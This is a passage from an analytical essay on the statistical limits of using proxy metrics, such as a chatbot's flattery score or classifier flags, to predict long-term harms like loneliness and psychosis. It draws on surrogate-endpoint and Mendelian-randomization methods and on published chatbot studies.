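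The biggest companies could instead run larger surveys, since they have enough users. Detecting an effect of 0.001 SD without any adjustment takes 32 million respondents in total, less than 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users. But if only one in ten people answers, testing a single change requires asking 320 million people.

At that scale, bias from who answers the survey may be a bigger problem than sampling noise. Suppose a change annoys some lonely users so much that they ignore the survey. If they would have made up 0.5% of their group's respondents and are 1 SD lonelier than average, their absence lowers the group's average loneliness by about 0.005 SD, which is five times the effect the company is trying to detect.

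The company could also test versions that differ more. Suppose an ordinary update changes flattery by 2 points and the test changes it by 10. If the effect grows in proportion, it will be five times as large, and the experiment will need only a twenty-fifth as many users. But the effect may not grow in proportion. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so results from extreme versions may not be a reliable guide to the effects of ordinary updates.

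Together, these methods make premise 2 plausible for a large company if typical effects are around 0.01 SD. With 10,000 users per group and a correlation of 0.9, about 23 experiments would be enough to detect the relation. If typical effects were around 0.001 SD, it would take about 650 experiments, and supporting a launch rule would take many more.

### How many users a rare harm requires

Everyone has a loneliness score, but few people have a psychotic episode, so most participants in an experiment on psychosis provide almost no information about the effect. The earlier figure of 0.07% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and is the share of people using ChatGPT in a given week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning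 or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one group.

OpenAI described these as initial estimates that could change materially. Its February 2026 update gives a larger number of users but no new prevalence figures. If the 0.07% rate still applied to 900 million users, that would be 630,000 people each week.

For a harm that affects a share p of users, detecting a relative change of r takes approximately

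n = 15.7 × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

users in each group, where 15.7 is the unrounded form of the earlier 16. For a 10% change in a rate of 0.07%, this gives about 2.2 million per group. For a 10% change in a rate of 0.15%, it gives about a million. Large jumps are much easier to find, since the company could detect a doubling from 0.07% with about 34,000 users per group. But an increase of 10% across ChatGPT's whole user base would be 63,000 more people every week, and most experiments would miss it.

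A longer experiment might need fewer users. If different people showed signs each week, about 1.8% of users would show them at some point in six months, and 85,000 users per group would be enough to detect a 10% change. If the same people showed signs every week, the share would stay at 0.07% and the company would still need 2.2 million users per group. OpenAI's weekly figure is compatible with either case.

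Adjusting for starting scores does little to help detect effects on rare events, because few measures predict who will have one. Focusing on people at higher risk may be more useful. If their rate is ten times as high, the company would need only about 220,000 users per group.

Rates at another company look similar. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential", in which the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information, for example, in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

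These rates count conversations and OpenAI's count users, so they aren't directly comparable. But a company that counted conversations would face the same difficulty. Detecting a 10% change in a rate of 0.076% takes about 2.1 million conversations per group, and more if many of the conversations come from the same people.

### Why most flags for a rare harm can be wrong

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so a company has to find rare cases with a classifier, a program that flags conversations or users. Even an accurate classifier makes many false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose one catches 90% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9% of the others unflagged (its specificity). With a prevalence of 0.07%, a million users would divide as follows:

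| | Show signs | Don't show signs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 |

About 61% of the flags are wrong, and the classifier flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

False alarms also make it harder to compare two versions of a chatbot. If a change increases real cases by 10%, from 700 to 770 per million, flags rise by only about 4%. Detecting that rise takes about 6.4 million users per group, nearly three times as many as with a perfect classifier.

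As with the flattery grader, the comparison is misleading if the change affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose the new version is better at fiction, so more people use it to write stories about conspiracies, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. That adds 100 flags per million users, more than the 63 that a real 10% increase in cases would add, so this harmless change would look worse than one that caused thousands of crises.

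Published classifiers are less accurate than the one in this example. The one in *AI Psychosis* (2026) learned to recognize delusion-related language from 3,000 Reddit posts, half of them from forums where such language is common. On posts it hadn't seen, 94% of its flags were correct and it caught 88% of the delusion-related posts. Its reported scores imply a false-alarm rate between 2% and 6%. At a prevalence of 0.07%, between 97% and 99% of its flags would be wrong. The researchers built it to track how language changes over simulated conversations, not to screen the public, but the drop in precision shows why a company shouldn't rely on a precision figure from a test set with many positive cases.

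Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of the human rating. This is reassuring about the overall pattern, but a classifier could do this well and still regularly rate moderate cases as severe. Severe cases make up less than one conversation in a thousand, so a few such mistakes could change their measured rate a lot.

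One remedy is to have people review every flag. In an experiment with 2.5 million users per group, the example classifier would flag about 8,000 people, which is few enough to review. If the reviewers removed every false alarm, an experiment of that size could detect a 10% change.

But reviewers disagree too. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), three reviewers judged whether messages endorsed a delusion, excluding jokes and fiction. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.60 for the chatbot's messages and 0.53 for the users' (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model labeling users' messages flagged 80% of those that at least two reviewers had marked, but a third of the messages it flagged had not been marked by at least two reviewers.

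### Signs in a chat and harm in a person's life

Even a perfect count of the signs of harm in chats would not measure the harm itself. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript. An agitated person and a calm one can write much the same thing. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and patients whose thoughts seem completely detached from reality may be no danger to anyone.

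Some harms never appear in the text of a user's conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm from users and people close to them. Respondents described lost sleep in 15.7% of cases and compulsive use in 13.0%. A company might infer compulsive use from its logs, but it would learn about lost sleep only if the user mentioned it or the company asked. The respondents chose to report a harm, so the figures don't measure how common these harms are among all users.

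Sharma and colleagues looked within each conversation for evidence that harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had drafted. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actions that seemed to go against the user's own values in 0.018%. They think these rates are probably lower bounds, because users who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

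The difference matters most when a change affects what people write. Suppose a new version responds to the first sign of a delusion by recommending a doctor and ending the conversation. Some users will get help, but others will learn not to mention the subject or will take it to another chatbot. The number of flagged conversations falls in either case, so the company can't tell from the flags whether people are better off. Morrin notes that psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when treatment ends abruptly, so a company shouldn't assume that refusing to continue a conversation is harmless.

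OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. Like the flattery score, this figure measures the chatbot's replies, and it is little help in estimating how many fewer people became ill. Clinicians who rated such replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes between measurements of live use, which can track how common a risk is, and offline tests, which use long, difficult conversations close to a worst case. Offline tests solve the problem of rarity because every conversation in them is relevant. A company could use them to measure quite precisely how a change affects the model's replies in such conversations, but not how it affects people.

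Morrin recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behavior. He also proposes that patients donate transcripts and consent to researchers linking them to health records of hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. These records would provide the right kind of outcome, but admissions are presumably rarer than signs in chats, so an experiment that measured admissions would need even more participants.

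### When harm is concentrated in a few users

In severe cases, a person can exchange more than 20,000 messages with an AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of 19 people, which contained about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The study looked only at people whose use had gone badly, so its data can't be used to estimate how many heavy users come to harm.

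A single heavy user can distort an experiment that counts messages. Suppose each group has 10,000 users who send 100 messages each, and the company flags one message in 10,000 for signs of a delusion. It would expect about 100 flagged messages per group. One additional user with 20,000 messages, 1% of them flagged, would add 200 and triple the count. Because the experiment randomly assigns users, not individual messages, the company should treat those 200 messages as one observation. Counting users with at least one flagged message avoids the problem, but it gives someone with one flagged message the same weight as someone with hundreds.

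A change can also improve the average while seriously harming a small group. Suppose a change makes the chatbot flatter users less, which reduces loneliness by 0.01 SD for 99% of them. It also makes the chatbot colder, which makes the other 1%, who have few people to talk to, 0.5 SD lonelier. Average loneliness falls by 0.0049 SD, so the change counts as an improvement under the company's launch rule, but with as many users as ChatGPT has, it would seriously harm nine million people.

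*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) studies cases of this kind. In the simplest version of the paradox, a treatment doesn't worsen the surrogate for anyone, and a better surrogate doesn't worsen the outcome for anyone, yet the treatment still harms some people. The paper's medical example is warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause serious or fatal bleeding in some patients.

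Ma and colleagues also construct a numerical example in which the treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points, helping 26.5% of people and harming 23.5%. The ordinary surrogate paradox doesn't occur in this example and the Prentice criterion holds, so a proxy can meet that criterion without revealing harm to almost a quarter of the population. They prove that the individual paradox can't occur either if the proxy has only two values and carries the treatment's whole effect, but this guarantee fails for proxies with three or more values, such as a flattery score.

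A randomized experiment generally can't show what share of people a change harms, because nobody experiences both versions over the same six months. If 50% of the control group and 47% of the treatment group are lonely, the change may have helped 3% of people and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 50% and harmed 47%. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the data can't rule it out because both would produce the same survey results.

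A company can measure average effects in groups that it chooses in advance. If it knew which 1% of users had few people to talk to, it could detect an increase of 0.5 SD with 64 of them in each arm of the experiment. Detecting the average effect across all users would take about 670,000 users in each arm. The company has to define the groups by what it knew before the experiment, since the product change may influence who becomes a heavy user. It also has to limit the number of groups, because if it runs independent tests on 20 unaffected groups at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

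One reasonable way to choose participants is by the topics they discussed before the experiment. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. People who mostly discussed relationships are therefore more informative participants than people who mostly wrote code.

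Medical history is of limited use for identifying users at risk. Only 32.4% of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis, though some respondents may have left out their history. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical center in which 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first psychotic episode. Monitoring only users with a known history of psychosis would have missed most of those patients.

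## Effects that do not pass through the proxy

Even if the company could measure every effect in its archive perfectly, it could mispredict change 201, because a product change can affect loneliness by routes other than flattery. Premise 3 requires these direct effects to be absent, or at least unrelated to the effects on flattery. For each change,

effect on loneliness = slope × effect on flattery + direct effect

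or, in symbols, τY = β × τS + π.

Suppose each point of flattery adds 0.005 SD of loneliness, and a new release cuts flattery by 4 points. On its own, this would lower loneliness by 0.020 SD. But the release also gives the chatbot a memory and a warmer tone. Some users now spend evenings with it that they used to spend with friends, which adds 0.030 SD. The total is

(0.005 × −4) + 0.030 = +0.010 SD

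Users end up lonelier, a case of the surrogate paradox.

The launch rule allows for some direct effect, because its margin of error includes the usual scatter around the line. In the flattery example, that scatter had a standard deviation of 0.010 SD, so a direct effect of 0.030 SD is three times as large. Under a normal distribution, an effect that large would occur in about one change in 740. A release that combines several new features could easily have one.

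The company can't work out the direct effect from this release alone. A rise of 0.010 SD with a 4-point fall in flattery would also fit a slope of −0.0025 and no direct effect. To separate the direct effect from the effect through flattery, the company needs many experiments and an assumption about their direct effects.

### A weaker condition from genetics

Geneticists have the same problem in Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited gene variants as natural experiments. To learn whether high blood pressure causes heart disease, they check whether variants that raise blood pressure more also raise the risk of heart disease more. Each variant corresponds to a product change, blood pressure to the proxy, and heart disease to the outcome. A variant that also affects the risk of heart disease other than through blood pressure has a direct effect.

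Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, showed that researchers can recover the right slope even if every variant has a direct effect. The direct effects only have to be independent of the effects on the proxy. They called this condition InSIDE, for "Instrument Strength Independent of Direct Effect". In general,

estimated slope = true slope + (covariance of direct and proxy effects) / (variance of proxy effects)

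Four invented product changes show how much this can matter. Flattery effects are in percentage points, and loneliness effects are in thousandths of an SD. Each percentage point of flattery increases loneliness by 5 thousandths of an SD. Two of the four changes also increase loneliness directly by 20 thousandths, and the last three columns differ only in which two changes have this direct effect.

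| Change | Effect on flattery | Part carried by flattery | Total if A and D add 20 | Total if C and D add 20 | Total if A and B add 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −15 | +5 | −15 | +5 |
| B | −1 | −5 | −5 | −5 | +15 |
| C | +1 | +5 | +5 | +25 | +5 |
| D | +3 | +15 | +35 | +35 | +15 |
| **Fitted slope** | | | **5** | **9** | **1** |

If the direct effects are in A and D, the covariance is zero and the slope is correct. If they are in C and D, the covariance is (1 × 20 + 3 × 20)/4 = 20. The variance of the flattery effects is 5, so the slope is too high by 20/5 = 4. The company would then estimate that a two-point cut in flattery reduces loneliness by 0.018 SD, when the true figure is 0.010. If the direct effects are in A and B, it would estimate a reduction of only 0.002 SD from the same cut and might abandon a useful proxy.

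All three fitted lines have an intercept of 10, so a change that doesn't affect flattery would be expected to increase loneliness by 10 thousandths of an SD. Bowden and colleagues interpret the intercept as the average direct effect. A safety team should check it, since a clearly positive intercept suggests that something other than flattery is making users lonelier. The intercept is correct in all three cases only because the average effect on flattery is zero. Otherwise, an error in the slope would also make the intercept wrong.

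The result also depends on which version the company subtracts from which. *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization* (Lin, Pan and Pan, 2022) discusses the same problem in genetics, where researchers can code a variant in either direction. If the company recorded change C as removing a feature instead of adding it, both of its effects would switch sign, and the slope in the first case would rise from 5 to about 6. The company should pick one rule, such as new version minus old, and apply it to every experiment.

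### Why product teams may break the condition

Product teams usually want people to use the product more, so if flattery, warmth and memory all increase use, a team may add them in the same release. The changes that raise flattery most would then also have the largest direct effects, which would make the slope too steep. This can happen even when a team changes only the tone. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, steering a model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic.

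The opposite pattern is also plausible. A team that has to reduce flattery may expect use to fall and add memory or warmth to compensate, which would make the slope too shallow or even reverse it. I'm inferring both patterns from the teams' incentives, because there is little public evidence on how AI companies combine features. One example of the first pattern is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which OpenAI relied more heavily on both thumbs-up ratings and memory.

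Sigerson and colleagues report a related problem that a workshop participant called "metric gaming". A team might learn from past experiments that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days, then send users a notification every 7 days. This raises the early measure in a way that stops it from predicting the later one.

A distorted slope can still predict well for releases that combine features the way past releases did, but not for a change that separates those features. Change 201 would separate them if it only trained the model to flatter less.

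The company can't check the InSIDE condition with the archive alone. Ordinary regression always makes the changes' vertical distances from the fitted line uncorrelated with their flattery effects, so treating those distances as direct effects and testing for a correlation can't detect a violation. In the case with a slope of 9, the distances are +2, −6, +6 and −2, which look harmless. *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression* (Bowden, 2017) criticizes a similar test as circular and argues that checking the condition takes some kind of outside data.

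Bowden sees promise in methods that include several causes at once. A chatbot maker could grade warmth as well as flattery, and record which changes added memory. If C and D were the memory changes, including this in the regression would bring the slope back to exactly 5. This corrects only for routes the company has thought to measure.

### Which estimators survive direct effects

Bibaut and colleagues found that subtraction still gives the right slope if direct effects satisfy InSIDE. The slope depends only on the effect covariance and the variance of the proxy effects. Direct effects that satisfy InSIDE do not change either quantity, though they increase the variance of the loneliness effects. The same reasoning applies to the jackknife and experiment splitting.

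Limited-information maximum likelihood instead relies on the true effects lying exactly on a line, as they do when there are no direct effects. It estimates the direction in which the true effects don't vary. Direct effects move them off the line, so no such direction exists and the estimate is generally wrong. Bibaut and colleagues suggest that comparing the method's results with those from subtraction could reveal direct effects, but they leave developing such a test to future research.

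When direct effects are related to the proxy effects, all of these methods give a wrong slope. Bowden mentions alternatives that don't need the InSIDE assumption, including one based on the mode. In the simplest version, the company would divide each change's effect on loneliness by its effect on flattery and take the most common ratio. With direct effects in C and D, the ratios are 5, 5, 25 and about 12, so the mode is 5, which is the correct slope.

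Noise makes this much harder with real surveys. With 10,000 respondents per group, the standard error of the difference in loneliness between groups is 0.014 SD. For a change that moves flattery by one point, the standard error of the ratio would be almost three times the true slope.

Even a correct slope predicts only the part of the effect that passes through the proxy. For the release with memory and a warmer tone, it predicts that loneliness will fall by 0.020 SD. This is correct for flattery's contribution, but the release as a whole makes users lonelier.

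### Changes that stay in place

Unlike a job-training course, which ends, a chatbot's new tone keeps affecting users every day after the test. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023) point out in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that a lasting treatment has direct effects on later outcomes by definition. The surrogate index misses these effects because it is fitted to data from people who never had the new treatment, so it predicts what would happen if the change ended when the company measured the proxy.

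Suppose a change adds 0.002 SD of loneliness every week, and 90% of the accumulated effect carries over from each week to the next. After t weeks,

effect = 0.002 × (1 − 0.9^t) / (1 − 0.9)

The effect is then 0.004 SD after two weeks and 0.019 SD after 26. An index based on loneliness in week two would predict only 0.0003 SD in week 26, because it is built on the assumption that the effect only fades after week two.

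The chatbot maker's archive avoids this error for the first six months, because its past changes stayed in place for that whole period. But a feature such as memory may last for years, and the archive has no results covering that much time.

Tran and colleagues propose a method for lasting treatments:

1. Describe each user in each period by a state, such as how long they have been a customer and how much they use the product.
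2. Use the short experiment to learn how states and outcomes develop from one period to the next, with and without the change.
3. Apply those steps repeatedly to project the effect forward.

In a simulated streaming service, two periods of data were enough to recover the effects of treatments of any length, including permanent ones. The surrogate index estimated only the effect of a single period of treatment, however long the treatment lasted. The researchers also tested the method in a simulator of sepsis patients, but not on a real long-term experiment.

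The state has to include everything about a user that affects what happens next. When the researchers hid an important variable, the method severely underestimated the effect. For loneliness, that variable might be how many friends a person still calls, which chat logs don't reliably record. Small errors also compound. If the company in the example estimated the carryover at 80% instead of 90%, it would predict 0.010 SD after six months, about half the true effect.

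Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, tested a similar approach on real experiments at WeChat, a large Chinese social platform. One experiment gave about half of 1.3 million users shortcuts to recently used apps in their search history. The outcome was the number of days a week people searched. The researchers fitted models to five weekly measures of search activity, including the outcome itself, and used each week's predictions to predict the following week.

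The new method used data from the first two weeks to predict an effect of 1.347 in week seven, on the study's scale. The actual effect was 1.278. The ordinary surrogate index gave estimates that were much too low. Across two experiments, the new method reduced bias by about 60% on average compared with simpler forecasts. But it was noisier, and in five of the six main comparisons its mean squared error was higher than that of assuming the average early effect would continue.

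To use this method in the same way, a chatbot maker would have to survey people about loneliness every week. The relation between one week and the next would also have to stay the same over time, an assumption that Huang and colleagues could partly test. They couldn't test whether their five measures captured everything that links past treatment to later outcomes, so they checked how much the results changed when they left some measures out.

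### Harm that builds up to a threshold

Both methods project forward the changes they observe early, so they can miss a harm that starts only after enough exposure. Suppose flattering replies have no effect until a person has read 500 of them, and then the person stops asking friends for advice. At twenty replies a day, users reach 500 after 250 days if 10% of the replies are flattering, and after about 192 days if 13% are.

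A six-month experiment would find no difference between the groups because nobody would have reached the threshold, and a nine-month experiment would find none because everybody would have. The company would see the harm only during two months in between. Real people would have different thresholds, which would spread the effect over a longer period, but the six-month result could still be far too small.

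There is some evidence that long exposure matters, but none that harm begins at a threshold. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. In Zhao and colleagues' trial of going without AI, loneliness fell more among people with older accounts. A steady buildup of harm could explain both results as well as a threshold could.

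The company could add the total number of flattering replies to each user's state, but Tran and colleagues' method also requires data on users with and without the change in every state that the projection passes through. After two weeks, nobody has used the new version for six months. Long-standing users of the old version could partly fill this gap, but only if a flattering reply has the same effect whichever version writes it.

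### Users who adapt

In WeChat's other experiment, about half of 3.6 million users saw a panel of trending topics. For seven weeks the effect on searching fluctuated without a clear downward trend. After the eighth week it declined steadily, and WeChat decided not to launch the panel. The researchers suspect that the panel's novelty wore off slowly. Their method predicted the decline, but the forecasts they report use at least eight weeks of data, so these forecasts don't show that a shorter test would have been enough.

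A chatbot's users might learn to discount its praise, which would make the harm fade, or come to expect the same agreement from their friends, which would make it grow. A flattery score from a fixed set of conversations would be the same in week 1 and week 26, so it would not reflect this adaptation. If users adapt more to some product changes than to others, the difference acts like a direct effect.

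People can also adapt to one another. *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (2015) gives the example of an auction house that raises its reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. Revenue may rise at first, but bidders can change their strategies or move to another auction, so the long-term effect could be a loss. The paper defines the long-term effect as the effect after the whole system has settled. A small user-level experiment can show how its participants adjust to a new chatbot, but not how their friends, schools and employers would adjust if everyone had it.

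### Harm to people outside the experiment

When a user stops calling a friend, the friend loses contact too. Suppose a new version makes each user 0.010 SD lonelier and each of their five closest friends 0.002 SD lonelier. In a small test, few of those friends are participants, so the company measures an increase of 0.010 SD. After a full launch, each person is affected by their own use and by that of five friends, so average loneliness rises by 0.020 SD.

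Testing on more people doesn't solve this. If half of all users get the new version at random, both groups have equally many friends who use it. The spillover then makes both groups 0.005 SD lonelier and cancels out of the comparison.

If the ratio were the same for every change, the company could correct for this by doubling its estimates, but the ratio may vary. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people whose chatbot took their side in a conflict became less willing to repair the relationship. Much of the harm may fall on the other person in the conflict, whom the company never surveys. A change could therefore do real damage even if the company's users report no increase in loneliness.

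Huang and colleagues set such spillovers aside because people's use of WeChat search depends mainly on their own experience of it. That seems reasonable for search, but not for a harm that consists of people seeing less of one another.

Some harms appear only when many people change their behavior. Denton and colleagues describe a concern that people who get answers from AI will learn less and so contribute less to shared knowledge. They also warn that if many people come to prefer one-sided, undemanding relationships, norms of reciprocity could weaken. The evidence for these effects on society is more speculative than that for effects on individuals.

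An experiment with 10,000 people in each group is too small to change a social norm. An experiment with 100 million might change it, but the control group would live under the new norm too. The effect would not appear in the difference between the groups, and so would not appear in any slope the company estimated from its archive.

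## Whether past experiments represent the next change

Suppose the chatbot maker has accurate six-month results for its 200 past changes and has estimated the slope correctly for them. The company now wants to apply that slope to change 201. Premise 4 is that it can, because change 201 belongs to the same class as the past 200.

Schultzberg states this as an assumption of exchangeability. Each change has a true effect on the proxy and a true effect on the outcome, and these pairs, including the next change's, are assumed to be independent draws from a single distribution. It is as if the company had put every change it might make into an urn, drawn 200 for the archive, and then drawn change 201. The changes can differ a great deal from one another, but the company must have no reason to expect a different relation between proxy and outcome for the next one.

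Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop noted that decision-makers tend to know how a new experiment differs from earlier ones, and thought it appropriate to adjust the prediction accordingly. That seems sensible, but the margin of error calculated from past experiments doesn't apply to a prediction adjusted by judgment.

### From a social feed to a chatbot

Using social media companies' past experiments to validate a proxy for a chatbot is the least plausible of the steps a company might take, although those companies have run far more experiments than chatbot makers. The workshop participants generally agreed that a proxy performs well only among experiments of the same class, and that a formula learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for a change to ranking, even on the same platform.

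Past experiments on feeds are even less representative of changes to a chatbot. A feed selects posts that other people wrote, so it has no flattery score, and the platforms rarely measured loneliness. A chatbot maker can learn general lessons from these experiments, such as how slowly effects on retention develop, but it can't use them to estimate how much loneliness changes with flattery.

### From a prompt edit to a new model

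The relation between early and long-term effects can also differ among changes within one company. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each of about 1,000 metrics, it found the 50 results whose early effects were most similar, then tested whether the relation differed between this group and the remaining experiments. About 77% of the tests were significant at the 5% level, compared with the 5% or so expected if one straight line described all the experiments.

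This is good evidence that a single line does not fit all the experiments, but it does not necessarily show that they belong to more than one class. The researchers grouped experiments by the same early effects they used for prediction, so one curved relation shared by every experiment could produce the same result. The tests also reuse the same experiments, so they are far from 1,000 independent findings.

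Hartog and colleagues recommend fitting the line only to the past experiments most similar to the new one. They used cross-validation to choose how many to include, which came to about a quarter of the archive, though they had capped it at a third. A quarter of the chatbot maker's archive would be 50 changes.

Replacing the underlying model changes a chatbot more than editing its prompt does. A prompt edit that discourages praise mostly leaves the chatbot's knowledge and abilities unchanged, while a new model may alter its humor, accuracy and warmth at once. Any of these changes could affect loneliness directly.

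There is some evidence on whether the proxy itself remains valid when moving from past experiments to the next change. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each of about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. A model grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behavior, including emotional reliance. The researchers then compared the rates of these behaviors with those in live ChatGPT conversations.

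For three of the models, the old conversations predicted live rates to within a factor of about three on average. They also revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which had learned to use web search as a calculator. But for six behaviors related to agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors.

A factor of three is enough to distinguish rare failures from common ones, but not to detect that flattery has fallen from 10% of replies to 8%. The old conversations were somewhat better suited to comparing models. Within each type of behavior, models' rankings on old conversations and in live use had an average correlation of 0.57. The study measured models' behavior but not users' outcomes, so it supports only part of premise 4. After replacing its model, a company might still measure flattery reasonably well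 even if the same amount of flattery now does more or less harm than before.

### From this year's users to next year's

Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments can include too many highly active users, and that the user base changes as new people join. Either can change the average slope even if each person responds the same way as before. In the earlier example of the surrogate paradox, each point of flattery added 0.001 SD of loneliness for most users and 0.020 SD for socially isolated ones. If 10% of users are isolated, the average slope is 0.0029. If 20% are, it is 0.0048, about two-thirds higher.

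Discarding old experiments would keep the archive current but leave fewer data points. Hartog and colleagues note that a larger archive offers closer matches but also contains older experiments, so adding data could make predictions better or worse.

Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, offer a way to allow for such shifts. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the relation between a surrogate and an outcome stays the same from one study to the next, since both the population and the way people receive the treatment may differ. Their method has three steps:

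1. Use several past studies to estimate the typical relation and how much it has varied.
2. Generate many plausible relations for the new study, such as 500, and use each to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome.
3. Count the share of predictions in which the treatment is harmful.

If 40 of the 500 predictions show harm, the estimated risk of a surrogate paradox is 8%. This method is more realistic than assuming a fixed relation between the proxy and the outcome, but it still treats each new study as a random variation on the old ones, so it can't account for a shift much larger than those in past studies. It also requires data on both the proxy and the outcome for each person, so the chatbot maker would have to grade its users' real chats.

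### How pooling creates false validity

Schultzberg gives an example of how mixing classes of changes can make a worthless proxy look excellent. To apply it to flattery, suppose half of the past changes are prompt edits and half are new models. In arbitrary units, prompt edits lower both flattery and loneliness by 3 on average, and new models raise both by 3. Within each class, the effects on flattery and loneliness each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated.

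Across the whole archive, the difference between the class averages adds 9 to the covariance and to both variances. The covariance is therefore 9, each variance is 10, and

R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

With 200 changes, that would be high enough to pass the German rule for cancer surrogates. Yet the flattery score only helps the company tell prompt edits from new models, which it could already do. The score doesn't help the company predict which of two prompt edits will leave people less lonely.

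He also simulated a less extreme case, with an R² of 0.72 in one class and 0.02 in the other. The pooled R² was 0.27, which describes neither class. He fitted a launch rule to the pooled archive, with a 5% limit on the risk of a bad outcome, and applied it to the class in which the proxy was nearly useless. Under this rule, 9.8% of those changes shipped, and 10.6% of the shipped changes were bad, more than twice the limit. A rule fitted to that class alone had a threshold of 13.5 points, so every change went to an A/B test.

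Unidentified classes of changes can do more damage. In another simulation, one change in five came from a group in which the relation between proxy and harm was weaker and shifted. Exchangeability held because new changes came from the same mixture, and the estimated R² of 0.34 was close to the true 0.33. But with a limit of 10%, 26% of the shipped changes were bad. The overall relation was right on average but predicted harm poorly for the changes that scored well enough to ship.

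Schultzberg advises defining the classes before estimating anything and never pooling them. A company can test whether the slope differs between classes and whether its predictions hold for changes it left out of the fitting. These tests work only for differences the company has thought to look for.

### Sharing evidence between classes

Analyzing each class of changes separately leaves little data for each one. If the chatbot maker divided its archive into five equal classes, each would contain only 40 changes.

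*A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise and tries it on trials of drugs for advanced colorectal cancer. The proxy was how long patients lived without their tumors growing, and the outcome was how long they lived. The researchers first estimated a separate slope for each class of drug. They then fitted a model that treats the slopes as related, which pulls each one toward the average, especially for classes with few trials.

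| Drug class | Trials | Separate slope (95% interval) | Slope with shared evidence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) |
| Anti-angiogenic drugs, which limit a tumor's blood supply | 11 | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.69) |
| Anti-EGFR drugs, which block a growth signal | 9 | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.64) |

For anti-EGFR drugs, sharing evidence halves the width of the interval but doubles the estimate. If these drugs do follow a different relation, the new estimate is more precise but further from the truth. Papanikos and colleagues therefore developed a version that shares less evidence with a class whose slope looks different. When they simulated archives with one unusual class, this version generally estimated the slopes more accurately.

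A chatbot maker could use the same approach for prompt edits, memory features and new models. It wouldn't help much with the company's first voice mode, because the company would have no past experiments on voice and would have to predict entirely from other classes of change.

### Proxies close to the mechanism of harm

A better proxy might make these divisions unnecessary. At least one workshop participant thought that broad proxies could work across classes of experiments. Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments by the mechanisms they affect to reconcile this with the majority view. If warmth, memory and flattery all make people lonelier by reducing the time they spend with friends, a measure of that time might predict the effects of all three.

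Kidney medicine has a proxy of this kind, which is how quickly patients' kidneys lose their ability to filter blood. Odler and Fu (2024), in *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*, discuss a meta-analysis of 66 trials with 186,312 participants, covering 17 treatments and four broad groups of disease. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports a trial-level R-squared of 0.97 for the decline over three years, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.00. Treatments that didn't affect the decline had, on average, little or no effect on the outcome.

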